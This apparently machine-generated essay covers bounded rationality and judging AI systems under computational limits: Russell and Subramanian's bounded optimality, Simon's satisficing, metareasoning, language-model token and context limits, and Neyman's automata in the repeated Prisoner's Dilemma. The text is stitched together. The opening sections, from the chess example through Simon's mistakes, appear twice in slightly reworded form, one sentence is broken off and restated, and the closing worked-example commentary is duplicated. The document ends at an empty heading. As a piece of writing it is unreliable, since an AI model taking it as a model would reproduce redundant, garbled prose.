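# Judging the rationality of AI systems against task difficulty and limits on computation

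## What does it mean to call a computing system rational?

In economics and decision theory, a rational agent takes the action it can expect to turn out best, given what it knows. Finding that action takes computation, and every real machine has finite speed and memory, so on all but the smallest problems it has to act before it can finish. Since the 1940s, researchers have developed theories of rationality that start from this limit, first for people and firms and later for computer programs. Most of the vocabulary for judging current AI systems comes from these theories.

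A chess program that follows every line of play to the end of the game would find the best move, but it might take 10^50 times too long, according to Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). If a player has three minutes for a move, that is more than 10^34 times the present age of the universe. Is the program rational if it would never choose a bad move but would lose every game on time?

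An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, regardless of whether or how it thinks. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. In *Human Nature in Politics*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1985) defines the expected utility of an action as the average of those numbers over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two gambles. The first carries an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20, and the second has the same stakes but a two-thirds chance of losing. For someone who cares only about money, the first is worth €5 on average and the second nothing. In Russell and Subramanian's scheme, the utility function comes from whoever sets the problem, and the agent need not contain any representation of it.

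An agent consists of an architecture, which is the machine that runs it, and a program, which is the instructions the machine runs. The architecture determines which programs are possible. A budget is the amount of computing, time or money, or the number of actions, that somebody allows the agent for a task. The slow chess program has a flawless rule for choosing moves, but the rule is useless because the program can't finish applying it within its budget.

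### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four properties that people have meant when they called a system rational, and the chess program has only one of them.

In the classical sense, a perfectly rational agent chooses at every moment the action with the highest expected utility given the available information, with no allowance for the computation needed to find it. The agent need not be omniscient, since it averages utility over its own beliefs and may be unlucky or misinformed, but it must have the answer the moment it needs it. Because computing takes time, perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments.

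A calculatively rational system, such as the slow chess program, eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Much of early AI research aimed at this property. Researchers wrote programs that were correct in principle, then looked for shortcuts to make them fast enough to use. Russell and Subramanian suspected, but said they could not prove, that such designs are a poor starting point. They objected that the chess program is slow and that it also ignores the clock, which is part of the game. It keeps searching even after its flag falls, which signals that it has lost on time. Even if a function is computable, meaning that some program eventually returns its value, an agent may still be unable to produce that value at the right moment.

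An agent with metalevel rationality picks the best combination of computation and action, so it weighs which lines of play are worth examining and when to stop. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Computational Limits*, plots an example in which the quality of the best action found so far rises with time, but so does the penalty for waiting. That agent should compute for about 2.5 units of time and then act. If it continues past 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its first guess. But the agent does not have the graph. Estimating what another minute of thought would bring is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem, and it takes up some of the same limited time. Chess programs use rough rules to limit how far they look ahead, and nobody has reason to think those rules are the best ones.

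Bounded optimality is a property of programs, whereas the other three concern actions or deliberations. A program has it if, in a given environment, it does at least as well as any other program its machine could run. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, argues that some program always meets this standard, because a finite machine can run only a finite set of programs, and one of them, or a small group of equals, does better on average than the rest. He even says that for a bounded system "there is no notion of rational action that makes sense", because the question of what to do when you cannot calculate what to do has no answer. One can only ask how to set up such a system to do best on average across the decisions it will face.

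The slow chess program fails this test badly, because any program that plays a passable move within three minutes beats it on the same machine. The program that passes will still blunder sometimes, but its blunders count against it only if another program for that machine would have scored better overall. The best program may be different on a faster machine. A best program can also exist without anyone knowing which one it is, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they are not ready to name the best chess program for a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory.

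### What Simon meant by bounded rationality

Simon had come to a similar complaint decades earlier, after studying Milwaukee's public recreation programme in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran it together. They agreed on their aims but quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. The remedy in economics textbooks was to move money from one to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that the managers could not do this because no one had any measure of what a dollar produced in either place, and the two managers had different ideas of what a playground was for.

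In the classical model, the chooser knows all the alternatives, can work out the consequences of each, and can compare those consequences on one scale. Simon wanted a model for choosers who must search for alternatives, foresee consequences badly, and may have no single scale. He called this bounded rationality, and it covers behaviour that is as effective as the chooser's knowledge and means of solving problems allow.

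Simon's best-known mechanism is satisficing. The chooser forms an aspiration, a level that an option must reach to be good enough, then looks at options one at a time and stops at the first that reaches it. A house seller who satisfices sets a price and accepts the first offer at or above it. Aspirations change with experience, rising where good options are plentiful and falling where they are scarce. An economist might want the seller to keep searching until the expected gain from one more offer equals the cost of waiting for it. Simon had shown in 1956 that the problem can be written that way, but he objected that the seller would then have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complicated to calculate.

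In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon calls a choice substantively rational if it is the right one for the goal and the situation, and procedurally rational if it comes from appropriate deliberation. He reports psychological studies of the time which found that expert chess players look at fewer than a hundred branches before most moves, rely on a large store of remembered patterns, and stop when a move seems good enough. The problem of finding the shortest tour through many cities has a best answer, but no computer can find it once there are enough cities, so useful advice has to concern procedures for finding good tours.

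Simon's bounded rationality has become associated with irrationality, although it was not a theory of irrationality. The economist Gary Becker called any departure from maximising utility "irrational", and Simon remarked in a footnote that bounded rationality would count as irrationality in Becker's terminology, so their disagreement there is over a word. In *The rationality wars*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2024) complains that economists later took over Simon's term to mean optimisation under constraints, while psychologists who study cognitive biases used it to mean the opposite of rationality. Gigerenzer acknowledges that he took part in this dispute, but both usages are easy to find, so readers have to check which one a writer means by "boundedly rational".

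Simon's notion does leave room for plain mistakes. He describes an experiment in which people predict the next symbol in a random sequence where one symbol turns up 70 per cent of the time. Always guessing the common symbol would be right 70 per cent of the time. Almost nobody does it. People look for a pattern, guess each symbol about as often as it appears, and are right 58 per cent of the time. The better rule takes less thought than the worse one, so a shortage of computing power cannot by itself excuse the loss. (A habit of looking for patterns may still pay in a world where most sequences have them, which is one reason why the choice of environment matters so much to the verdict.)

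I think Simon's objection to the house seller's calculation mostly doesn't apply to bounded optimality, even though bounded optimality is a form of optimisation under constraints.

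## What does it mean to call a computing system rational?

In economics and decision theory, a rational agent takes the action it can expect to turn out best, given what it knows. Finding that action takes computation, and every real machine has finite speed and memory. On all but the smallest problems, no machine can finish the computation before it has to act. Theories of rationality for limited agents start from this fact. Researchers have developed these theories since the 1940s, first for people and firms and later for computer programs, and the theories supply much of the vocabulary for judging current AI systems.

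A chess program could find the right move by following every line of play to the end of the game, but this might take 10^50 times too long, according to Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). If a player has three minutes for a move, that is more than 10^34 times the present age of the universe. Is such a program rational if it would never choose a bad move but would lose every game on time?

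An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, regardless of whether or how it thinks. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. In *Human Nature in Politics*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1985) defines the expected utility of an action as the average of those numbers over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two gambles. The first carries an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20, and the second has the same stakes but a two-thirds chance of the loss. For someone who cares only about money, the first is worth €5 on average and the second nothing. In Russell and Subramanian's scheme, the utility function belongs to whoever sets the problem, and the agent need not contain any representation of it.

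Internally, an agent consists of an architecture, which is the machine, and a program, which is the set of instructions the machine runs. The architecture determines which programs are possible. A budget is the amount of computing, time or money, or the number of actions, that somebody allows the agent for a task. The slow chess program has a flawless rule for choosing moves, but its budget is too small for the rule to be useful.

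### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four properties that people have meant by calling a system "rational", and the chess program has only one of them.

Perfect rationality, the classical notion, means choosing at every moment the action with the highest expected utility given the available information, however much computation that takes. The agent need not be omniscient, since it averages over possible outcomes using its own beliefs, and it may be misinformed or unlucky. But it must have the answer the moment it needs it. Because computing takes time, perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments.

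The slow chess program is calculatively rational, meaning that it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Much early AI research aimed for this property. Researchers wrote programs that were correct in principle, then looked for shortcuts to make them fast enough to use. Russell and Subramanian suspected, but said they could not prove, that such designs are a poor starting point. They also objected that the chess program ignores the clock, which is part of the game, and keeps searching even after its flag falls to signal that it has lost on time. A function can be computable, in that some program eventually returns its value, even if an agent cannot produce that value at the right moment.

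An agent with metalevel rationality picks the best combination of computation and action, so it weighs which lines of play are worth examining and when to stop. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Computational Limits*, plots an example in which the quality of the best action found so far rises with time, but so does the penalty for waiting. That agent should compute for about 2.5 units of time and then act. If it continues past 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted on its first guess. In practice, an agent does not have this graph. Estimating what another minute of thought would bring is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem, and it uses up the same limited time. Chess programs use rough rules to limit how far they look ahead, and nobody has shown that those rules are the best ones.

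A program has bounded optimality if, in a given environment, it does at least as well as any other program its machine could run. Russell (2017) defends this standard in *Defining Intelligence* by arguing that some program always meets it. A finite machine can run only a finite set of programs, and at least one of them must do as well on average as any other. He says that for a bounded system "there is no notion of rational action that makes sense", because the question of what to do when you cannot calculate what to do has no answer. One can only ask how to set up such a system so that it does best on average across the decisions it will face.

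The slow chess program fails this test badly, because any program that plays a passable move within three minutes beats it on the same machine. The program that passes will still blunder sometimes, but it passes as long as no other program for that machine would have scored better overall. The best program may be different on a faster machine. We can also know that a best program exists without knowing which one it is. Russell and Subramanian admit that they are not ready to name the best chess program for a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory.

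### What Simon meant by bounded rationality

Simon had come to a similar complaint decades earlier, when he studied how Milwaukee ran its public recreation in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department managed it together. Their heads seemed to agree on their aims but quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between playground upkeep and play supervision. Economics textbooks recommended moving money from one to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that the managers could not do this because no one had any measure of what a dollar produced in either place, and the two managers had different ideas of what a playground was for.

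The classical model assumes that the chooser knows all the alternatives, can work out the consequences of each, and can compare the consequences on one scale. Simon wanted a model, which he called bounded rationality, for choosers who must search for alternatives, foresee consequences badly, and may have no single scale. It covers behaviour that is as effective as the chooser's knowledge and means of solving problems allow.

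Simon's best-known mechanism is satisficing. The chooser sets an aspiration, the level at which an option is good enough, then looks at options one after another and stops at the first that reaches it. A house seller who satisfices fixes a price and accepts the first offer at or above it. With experience, aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. An economist might prefer the seller to keep searching until the expected gain from one more offer equals the cost of waiting for it. Simon had shown in 1956 that the problem can be written that way, but he objected that the seller would then have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complicated to calculate.

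In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon reports from the psychological studies of the time that expert chess players seldom look at as many as a hundred branches before a move, rely on a large store of remembered patterns, and stop when a move seems good enough. He calls a choice substantively rational if it is the right one for the goal and the situation, and procedurally rational if it comes from appropriate deliberation. A shortest tour through many cities exists, but no computer can find it once there are enough cities, so useful advice has to concern procedures for finding good tours.

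Simon's bounded rationality was not a theory of irrationality, though it is still described as one. He and the economist Gary Becker disagreed here only about a word. Becker used "irrational" for any departure from maximising utility, and Simon remarked in a footnote that bounded rationality would count as irrationality in Becker's terminology. In *The rationality wars*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2024) complains that economists later used Simon's term to mean optimisation under constraints, while psychologists who study cognitive biases used it to mean irrationality. Gigerenzer acknowledges that he was a party to that quarrel, but it is still worth checking which sense a writer intends by "boundedly rational".

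Simon's notion does leave room for plain mistakes. He describes an experiment in which people predict the next symbol in a random sequence where one symbol turns up 70 per cent of the time. Always guessing the common symbol would be right 70 per cent of the time. Almost nobody does it. People look for a pattern, guess each symbol about as often as it appears, and are right 58 per cent of the time. The better rule takes less thought than the worse one, so a shortage of computing power cannot by itself excuse the loss. (A habit of looking for patterns may still pay in a world where most sequences have them, which is one reason why the choice of environment matters so much to the verdict.)

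Simon's objection to the house seller's calculation mostly does not apply to bounded optimality, even though bounded optimality is also a form of optimisation under constraints. A bounded-optimal program has to be the best one, but it need not work that out for itself, so a program that satisfices may qualify. The designer, or anyone judging the program, has to do the calculation, which can be difficult. Russell and Subramanian instead criticise Simon for leaving no general prescription. One could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but only with the rest of the agent's design held fixed.

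### What limits a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the standard design, the model makes one pass through a fixed stack of layers for each new token. The amount of computation depends on how long the text already is, not on how hard the next step is, so the decisive step in a proof gets about as much computation as the comma after it. To apply more computation to a problem, the model has to generate more text. It can do this with reasoning tokens, which it generates before its answer and which contain intermediate results that later tokens can build on.

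Operators cap the number of tokens a model may generate in one reply, and reasoning tokens usually count towards this output cap. A model that reaches the cap in the middle of its reasoning may return no answer, which a marking script will score as wrong. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the instructions, documents, tool results and the model's own earlier output.

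Many systems also wrap the model in a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions and decides when a run ends. Multiplying two long numbers token by token is slow and prone to error, but a tool call can run a line of code that does it at once. A count of tokens can therefore badly understate the computation available to a system that can run code. Harnesses often limit the number of tool calls as well. Limits on time and money also vary with the task. A help desk may allow a few seconds and a fraction of a cent for a reply, while a mathematician who wants a proof may allow days.

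Lack of information is a separate limit. When Simon set out his programme in 1955, he named access to information alongside computational capacity (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A model that has never encountered an obscure fact and cannot look it up will not find it by reasoning for longer.

The limits an operator sets are the nominal allowance. The effective computational limit is the computation the system can apply to the task in that set-up, which may be much less. For example, an agent may have a context window of 200,000 tokens. If its instructions take up 20,000 and it makes thirty tool calls that each return 5,000 tokens of logs, 30,000 tokens remain for everything the model has to write, or 15 per cent of the nominal figure. The harness may drop older text to make room, and the model then has to redo the lost work or go without it. A slow tool may also use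 up the time allowed before the tokens run out.

A model that stops with most of its budget unused is harder to classify, since nothing outside it made it stop. If the trained model counts as part of the program, stopping too early is a defect, because another program on the same hardware would have continued. If the trained model is instead treated as the machine, only the prompt and the harness can vary, and early stopping looks like another limit unless a different prompt would have prevented it. Russell and Subramanian's definitions fit either division, and the verdict can change depending on which one is used.

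Calling a system "rational for this task" has a definite meaning only once someone specifies the machine, the other programs it could have run, the range of situations that matter, and what counts as doing well. Until then, two people can disagree about whether the same model is rational and both be right under different assumptions.

Another question is what a capability test measures if the same model would have scored higher with more tokens. A wrong answer gets the same score whether the model ran out of tokens or reasoned badly, but the two problems call for different remedies.

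A program that does best on average can still do poorly on rare hard cases, because a good design uses its computation where it helps most often. A high success rate on tasks of one difficulty, however difficulty is measured, is therefore not enough to predict how often the system will fail on harder tasks, or whether it will fail in the same way each time.

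## What is the best a machine with limited computation can do?

A machine can do no better than its best program. Russell and Subramanian turned this idea into a definition exact enough to support theorems. For one very simple kind of machine, they found a program and proved that no other program of its kind could do better.

### The definition, step by step

Russell and Subramanian define an agent's behaviour before they introduce the machine that produces it. At each time step, the agent receives a percept, which is whatever its inputs deliver at that moment, and performs an action. An agent function, f, assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. The action can be null, which means that the agent does nothing while it is still computing. Delay is therefore part of behaviour, and an agent that moves its queen at once has a different agent function from one that makes the same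 move an hour later.

An environment, E, has a set of states and a starting state. A transition rule gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a filter determines how much of each state the agent perceives. Running f in E produces a history of states, and the utility function U gives that history a number, which is the value of the agent function:

V(f, E) = U(the history that f produces in E)

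A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face can average V over the possible ones, weighting each by its probability.

A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest average value among all agent functions. That definition makes no mention of a machine.

The architecture, M, is a fixed interpreter. At each step it takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest percept, executes a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. Each program l that M can run produces one agent function, and V(l, M, E) is the value of that function. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible for M if some program produces it on M. The perfectly rational function is usually not feasible. The bounded-optimal program is the best of those that remain:

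l_opt = the program l, among all that M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

If several programs tie for the highest value, they all qualify. The formula needs no separate penalty for thinking time, because a slow program returns null actions while the environment keeps changing, which lowers its V.

### Why an optimal program can give a wrong answer

Designers control a machine's actions only through its program, and there may be no program that takes the best action at every step. Russell and Subramanian therefore maximise over programs rather than individual actions. Their standard applies to a program's overall performance, so one bad answer is only weak evidence that the program falls short of it.

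Suppose a machine can run two programs on a hundred equally important questions. Program A gets 95 right. Program B uses a different shortcut and gets 90 right, including the five that A misses. The machine could have avoided each of A's mistakes by running B instead, but A is still the better program. Combining A's 95 correct answers with B's five would take a third program that recognises those five questions in time, and the machine may not be able to run one.

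*Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) points out a close parallel in machine learning. A learning algorithm restricted to a set of prediction rules picks the one with the lowest average error. That rule may get a particular case wrong even when the evidence favours another prediction, because no rule in the set gets every case right. The limit here is on which rules the system can express, rather than on computing time.

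A wrong answer may be irrational even if the policy that allowed it was rational. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5. They could avoid all such errors by checking every quick answer with explicit arithmetic, but that would take a lot of time and effort, and quick answers are often good enough. A sensible policy for when to check will therefore let some errors through. Under Simon's procedural rationality, the wrong answer is rational if it came from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects that this merges separate questions, since the checking policy may be rational even when the unchecked reasoning and the resulting belief are not. Bounded optimality is compatible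 with his view because it ranks programs and leaves open whether their individual answers are rational.

### Sorting mail before the next letter arrives

Russell and Subramanian found a bounded-optimal program for a simplified mail-sorting machine. The machine scans the postcode on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Letters arrive at irregular intervals. In the model, the arrival of the next letter signals the machine to act at once on the best recommendation it has.

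The machine has a set of ready-made decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each procedure has a run time and a quality, which is the expected reward for acting on its recommendation. A program is a fixed sequence of these procedures. When time runs out or the sequence ends, the machine follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

If the deadline is known, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If there is no deadline but the value of the result falls by a fixed amount c each second, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest quality minus c times its run time. Running several procedures in sequence can help only when the deadline is uncertain, because a quick procedure's result is then available if the deadline arrives before a slower one finishes.

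Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures, whose qualities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and whose run times are 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. If the machine runs them in that order, it has an answer of quality 0.2 from second 2 to second 7 and one of quality 0.5 after that, and the last procedure never finishes in time. The expected quality at the deadline is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the five-second procedure also gives 0.25, because the two-second delay to the better answer cancels the benefit of having an early one. If the quick procedure had a quality of 0.4, running it before the five-second one would give 0.35, while the best single procedure would give only 0.32.

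The paper proves that some best sequence always runs in increasing order of quality, and that some best sequence never puts a slower procedure before a faster one. These results rule out most of the possible orders. The paper then gives an algorithm that finds a bounded-optimal program for any known distribution of deadlines by building the best long sequences from shorter ones. For n procedures, the number of steps the algorithm needs grows with n² times their total run time, or with n² alone if deadlines follow an exponential distribution.

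A simulation with forty networks tested this result. It assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59 per cent after one second and 99 per cent after five. The machine could also reject a letter without reading it. At about six letters a minute, where both designs did best, the optimal sequence scored about 7 per cent higher than the best single network, with no extra computing power. When the gaps between letters were more variable, the sequence's score hardly changed and its lead over the single network grew. One simpler rule, choosing the network that would finish in time for half the letters, worked well only when letters came very fast. Another, choosing the network that would finish in time for 90 per cent of them, worked badly when letters came that fast.

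The 7 per cent figure depends on an assumed accuracy curve, and the sorter was simulated. The proof covers only fixed sequences of the given procedures. If one network could build on another's partial results, a program outside that class might do better. The model also assumes that every letter is equally hard to read, because quality depends only on run time. A real sorter should spend longer on a smudged postcode than on a printed one, but the model doesn't allow for this.

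The procedures do not have to be perfect. Suppose the machine learns them from examples, and each is within 0.02 of the best possible procedure with the same run time. Suppose also that its estimate of each procedure's quality is within 0.01 of the truth. Russell and Subramanian proved that the resulting program then falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. The estimation error counts twice because the machine may overrate the sequence it picks and underrate the one it should have picked.

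### Optimal up to a constant factor

Strict bounded optimality is fragile because making one instruction slightly faster can change which program is best. Computer scientists deal with the same problem by ignoring constant factors when they compare algorithms. They care whether a method sorts n items in about n log n steps or n² steps, but care much less about doubling the speed of either method.

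Russell and Subramanian define an asymptotic version of their standard in the same spirit. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal on M if there is some constant k such that, for every rival program l′,

V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E)

Here kM is the same machine made k times faster, or given k times the memory, and the same k has to work against all rival programs. This formula compares average performance over a range of environments. The worst-case form compares each program's lowest score at a given level of complexity, and the comparison has to hold only above some level. For an ordinary problem in which only correct answers score and faster ones score higher, the worst-case form picks out exactly the algorithms that computer science already calls optimal.

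They speed up the machine because giving the program more time would not work. These programs control how long they run, and in many tasks time passes whatever the program does.

With this looser standard, one program can work under many different time limits. This universal program runs a series of programs, each suited to a known deadline twice as long as the one before, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. When time runs out, it returns the best answer it has reached.

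Suppose a rival has a good answer ready after 5 seconds. The 8-second stage does at least as well as anything the rival could produce in that time. The stages up to and including that one take at most 15 seconds in total, so a machine four times as fast finishes them in under 4. In general, the first deadline that is long enough is less than twice the rival's time, and the stages up to it take less than twice that deadline, so the total is less than four times the rival's time. The universal program therefore needs a machine four times as fast to match every rival at every moment. If the stages are optimal only up to a constant factor, the machine must be faster by four times the largest of those factors.

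In the example with the original three procedures, the universal program runs the two-second procedure twice and then the seven-second one. On the original machine it is worth only 0.16, against 0.25 for the best program. On the machine four times as fast it is worth about 0.55, where the best program would be worth about 0.58. Asymptotic optimality therefore doesn't guarantee that a program is competitive on equal hardware. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with asymptotic optimality unless k were enormous, but someone who pays for computation by the second may find even a factor of four too expensive.

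The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, it stops at the signal. If each second costs money, the program's own answers do not show whether more work is worthwhile, so the designer sets an aspiration level in advance, equal to the quality at which the best program for that particular cost would act. The program stops as soon as a stage reaches that level, as in Simon's satisficing.

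### Deciding how long to think

Earlier, in 1971, the statistician I. J. Good had proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility in each decision while "taking into account deliberation costs". He called this type II rationality, to distinguish it from perfect rationality, which he called type I. Russell and Subramanian treat type II as another name for metalevel rationality, so it has the same weakness, because choosing what to think about also takes time.

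Thorstad illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The basic problem is which sum to choose. Since deciding takes effort, the full problem should also include choosing a method for deciding. But choosing a method takes effort too, so there should be a further problem of how to choose methods, and so on without end. Each new level increases the effort needed to solve the problem and soon adds very little benefit.

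Economists have tried to show that the series converges. In Barton Lipman's model, it reaches a limit that already includes every option for deliberating, and the rational agent takes the best option there. Philippe Mongin looked for a level above which further deliberation always leads to the same final action. Thorstad objects that real decision-makers with limited computation face nothing like these long or infinite chains of problems.

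Bounded optimality avoids the regress because it doesn't require the agent to choose its own method. A program may spend some of its time deciding how to use the rest, and V takes that time into account. Programs that do no such planning are evaluated by the same measure and may score higher. Type II rationality is equivalent to bounded optimality only if the designer is building an agent for a single decision in a single situation.

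Finding the best program also takes computation. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue that evolution, learning and childhood development have already done most of this search for people, so a person facing a decision can usually rely on a simple rule. They add that these processes have limits of their own, so we should not expect people's rules to be perfect. On this account, the regress is no longer a logical obstacle to defining the best program, but real agents will often fall short of it.

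#### The value of one more step

An agent that controls its own thinking needs a way to judge the next computation. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe the usual approach, which treats a computation as an action that may change what the agent knows and so improve its later choice. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the resources the computation uses.

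Suppose an agent can choose between an option worth 5 for certain and one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. Without more information, it should take the 5, because the other option is worth 4 on average. If one step of computing would reveal the uncertain value, the agent would switch if the value was 8, and would get 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 on average. The step improves the average result by 1.5, so it is worth taking if the time and other resources it uses are worth less than that. If the uncertain option could be worth at most 4.9, the step would be worthless, because the agent would take the 5 whatever it learned.

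Judging steps one at a time can also go wrong. Suppose a proof adds 1 to an agent's score when its fourth and final step is done, and each step subtracts 0.1. The first step looks like a loss on its own. An agent that stops before taking it scores 0, though finishing the proof would have scored 0.6.

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same trade-off to whole methods of thinking, which they call heuristics. Their objective is to choose, from the heuristics that a particular brain can execute, the one that maximises

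E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

The first term is the expected utility of the judgement or decision that the heuristic produces. The second term accounts for the time and attention that thinking takes away from later decisions. In it, t is how long the heuristic runs, ρ is the amount of mental resources it uses, and λ is what those resources would be worth elsewhere per unit of time. Another version of the formula averages over the environments that fit the agent's information to account for its limited knowledge of the world.

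Lieder and Griffiths derive this objective from bounded optimality. They define the best mind as the one that would do best over a whole life, then split that life into episodes so that they can study one decision at a time. Within an episode, λ stands in for everything the agent could have done later with the same resources. The result depends on λ, which has to be estimated, and an analyst who adjusts it until the behaviour looks right is open to the objection that any behaviour can be excused by citing limits. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a way to build models of thought rather than as a new standard for grading people.

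#### A worked example

A hypothetical agent answers correctly with probability 1 − 2^(−t) after t steps of thought. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth 0. The table shows the net value of stopping after each step, for two different penalties per step.

| Steps | Probability correct | Net value at 0.1 a step | Net value at 0.05 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
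| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.875 | **0.575** | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.5375 | **0.7375** |
| 5 | 0.96875 | 0.46875 | 0.71875 |

If each step carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should stop after three, because the fourth would improve its chance of being right by only 0.0625. If the penalty is 0.05, the agent should take the fourth step but not the fifth, which would add only about 0.031. Each time the penalty halves, the best stopping point moves one step later.

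If each step carries a penalty of 0.1, an agent does best to stop after three steps, when it is wrong one time in eight. Thinking longer would reduce its errors, but not by enough to justify the penalty. If the penalty is 0.05, stopping after three steps is a small mistake that loses 0.0125. So we can't say whether the agent stopped too early without knowing the penalty for each step.

The example also shows when an agent does better not to check whether it should keep deliberating. Suppose each step lowers the agent's score by 0.1, and checking whether to continue after each step lowers it by a further 0.02. The agent stops correctly after three steps, but its checks take off 0.06, which leaves 0.515. A program that always takes two steps and never checks gets 0.55. The best program always takes three steps without checking, and it gets 0.575 because its designer has done the calculation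 in advance. Checking might be worthwhile if problems differed in difficulty and a check could detect this. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models stop at sensible points.

Psychologists have made this kind of comparison with people. Lieder and Griffiths report studies in which participants worked at their own pace and earned points for correct judgments, such as whether more dots on a screen were moving left or right. Researchers calculated how much evidence a participant should gather before answering to earn the most points per second. Participants gathered more than this and answered too slowly, although psychologists have often concluded that people think too little and decide too quickly.

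### When memory is the limit

Memory limits can matter as much as time limits, and in games between several agents they can change everyone's best strategy. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman represents a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, including a starting state. Its current state determines its action, and that state and the other players' actions determine its next state. The automaton's size is its number of states.

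In some games, a smaller memory is simply a handicap. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. With unlimited memory, the players break even on average. Neyman reports Ben-Porath's results on long matches between automata, in which a player with more states gains almost nothing in the long run if its advantage is well short of exponential. But if the smaller automaton has n states and the larger has somewhat more than 2^n, the larger can identify its opponent's pattern and win nearly every round once n is large.

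In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't lead players with unlimited memory to cooperate. Both defect in the last round because defecting can't lose them any later cooperation. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own, leads to defection in every round. Neyman notes that people in experiments do cooperate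 to some extent.

Now suppose that the game lasts 100 rounds and each player must use an automaton with at least 2 but fewer than 100 states. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs only two. Against tit-for-tat, the only way to score higher than steady cooperation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. But the opponent makes the same move in every round until then, so the automaton can count rounds only by using a different state for each one, which takes 100 states. With fewer, neither player can improve on tit-for-tat, and the two cooperate throughout.

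Neyman's theorem of 1985 covers much larger automata. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players' limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of what full cooperation would earn. For k = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the limits could be anywhere from 100 to 100 million states, although 10,000 rounds may not be enough for the theorem to apply. Players may choose their automata at random, with fixed probabilities. Many of these automata have enough states to count the rounds, so tit-for-tat would no longer be safe. The equilibrium strategies instead make players keep track of a complicated pattern of play, which uses up the states they would need for counting.

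*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) keeps the usual assumption that players maximise their own utility and changes only which strategies are available. Russell and Subramanian regard its theorem as essentially a result about bounded optimality, because each player chooses a whole program in advance instead of one action at a time. The best program then depends on the other player's program and on the memory limit. In *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Neyman extended the result to other two-player games and showed that limiting only one player's memory can be enough.

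The limit makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two automata that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. For cooperation, the limit must also be tight enough relative to the length of the game. Neyman shows that if every player's number of states can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, at a fast enough rate, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as with no limit, and players in the Prisoner's Dilemma again defect in every round.

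## Can limits be used to excuse any behaviour?

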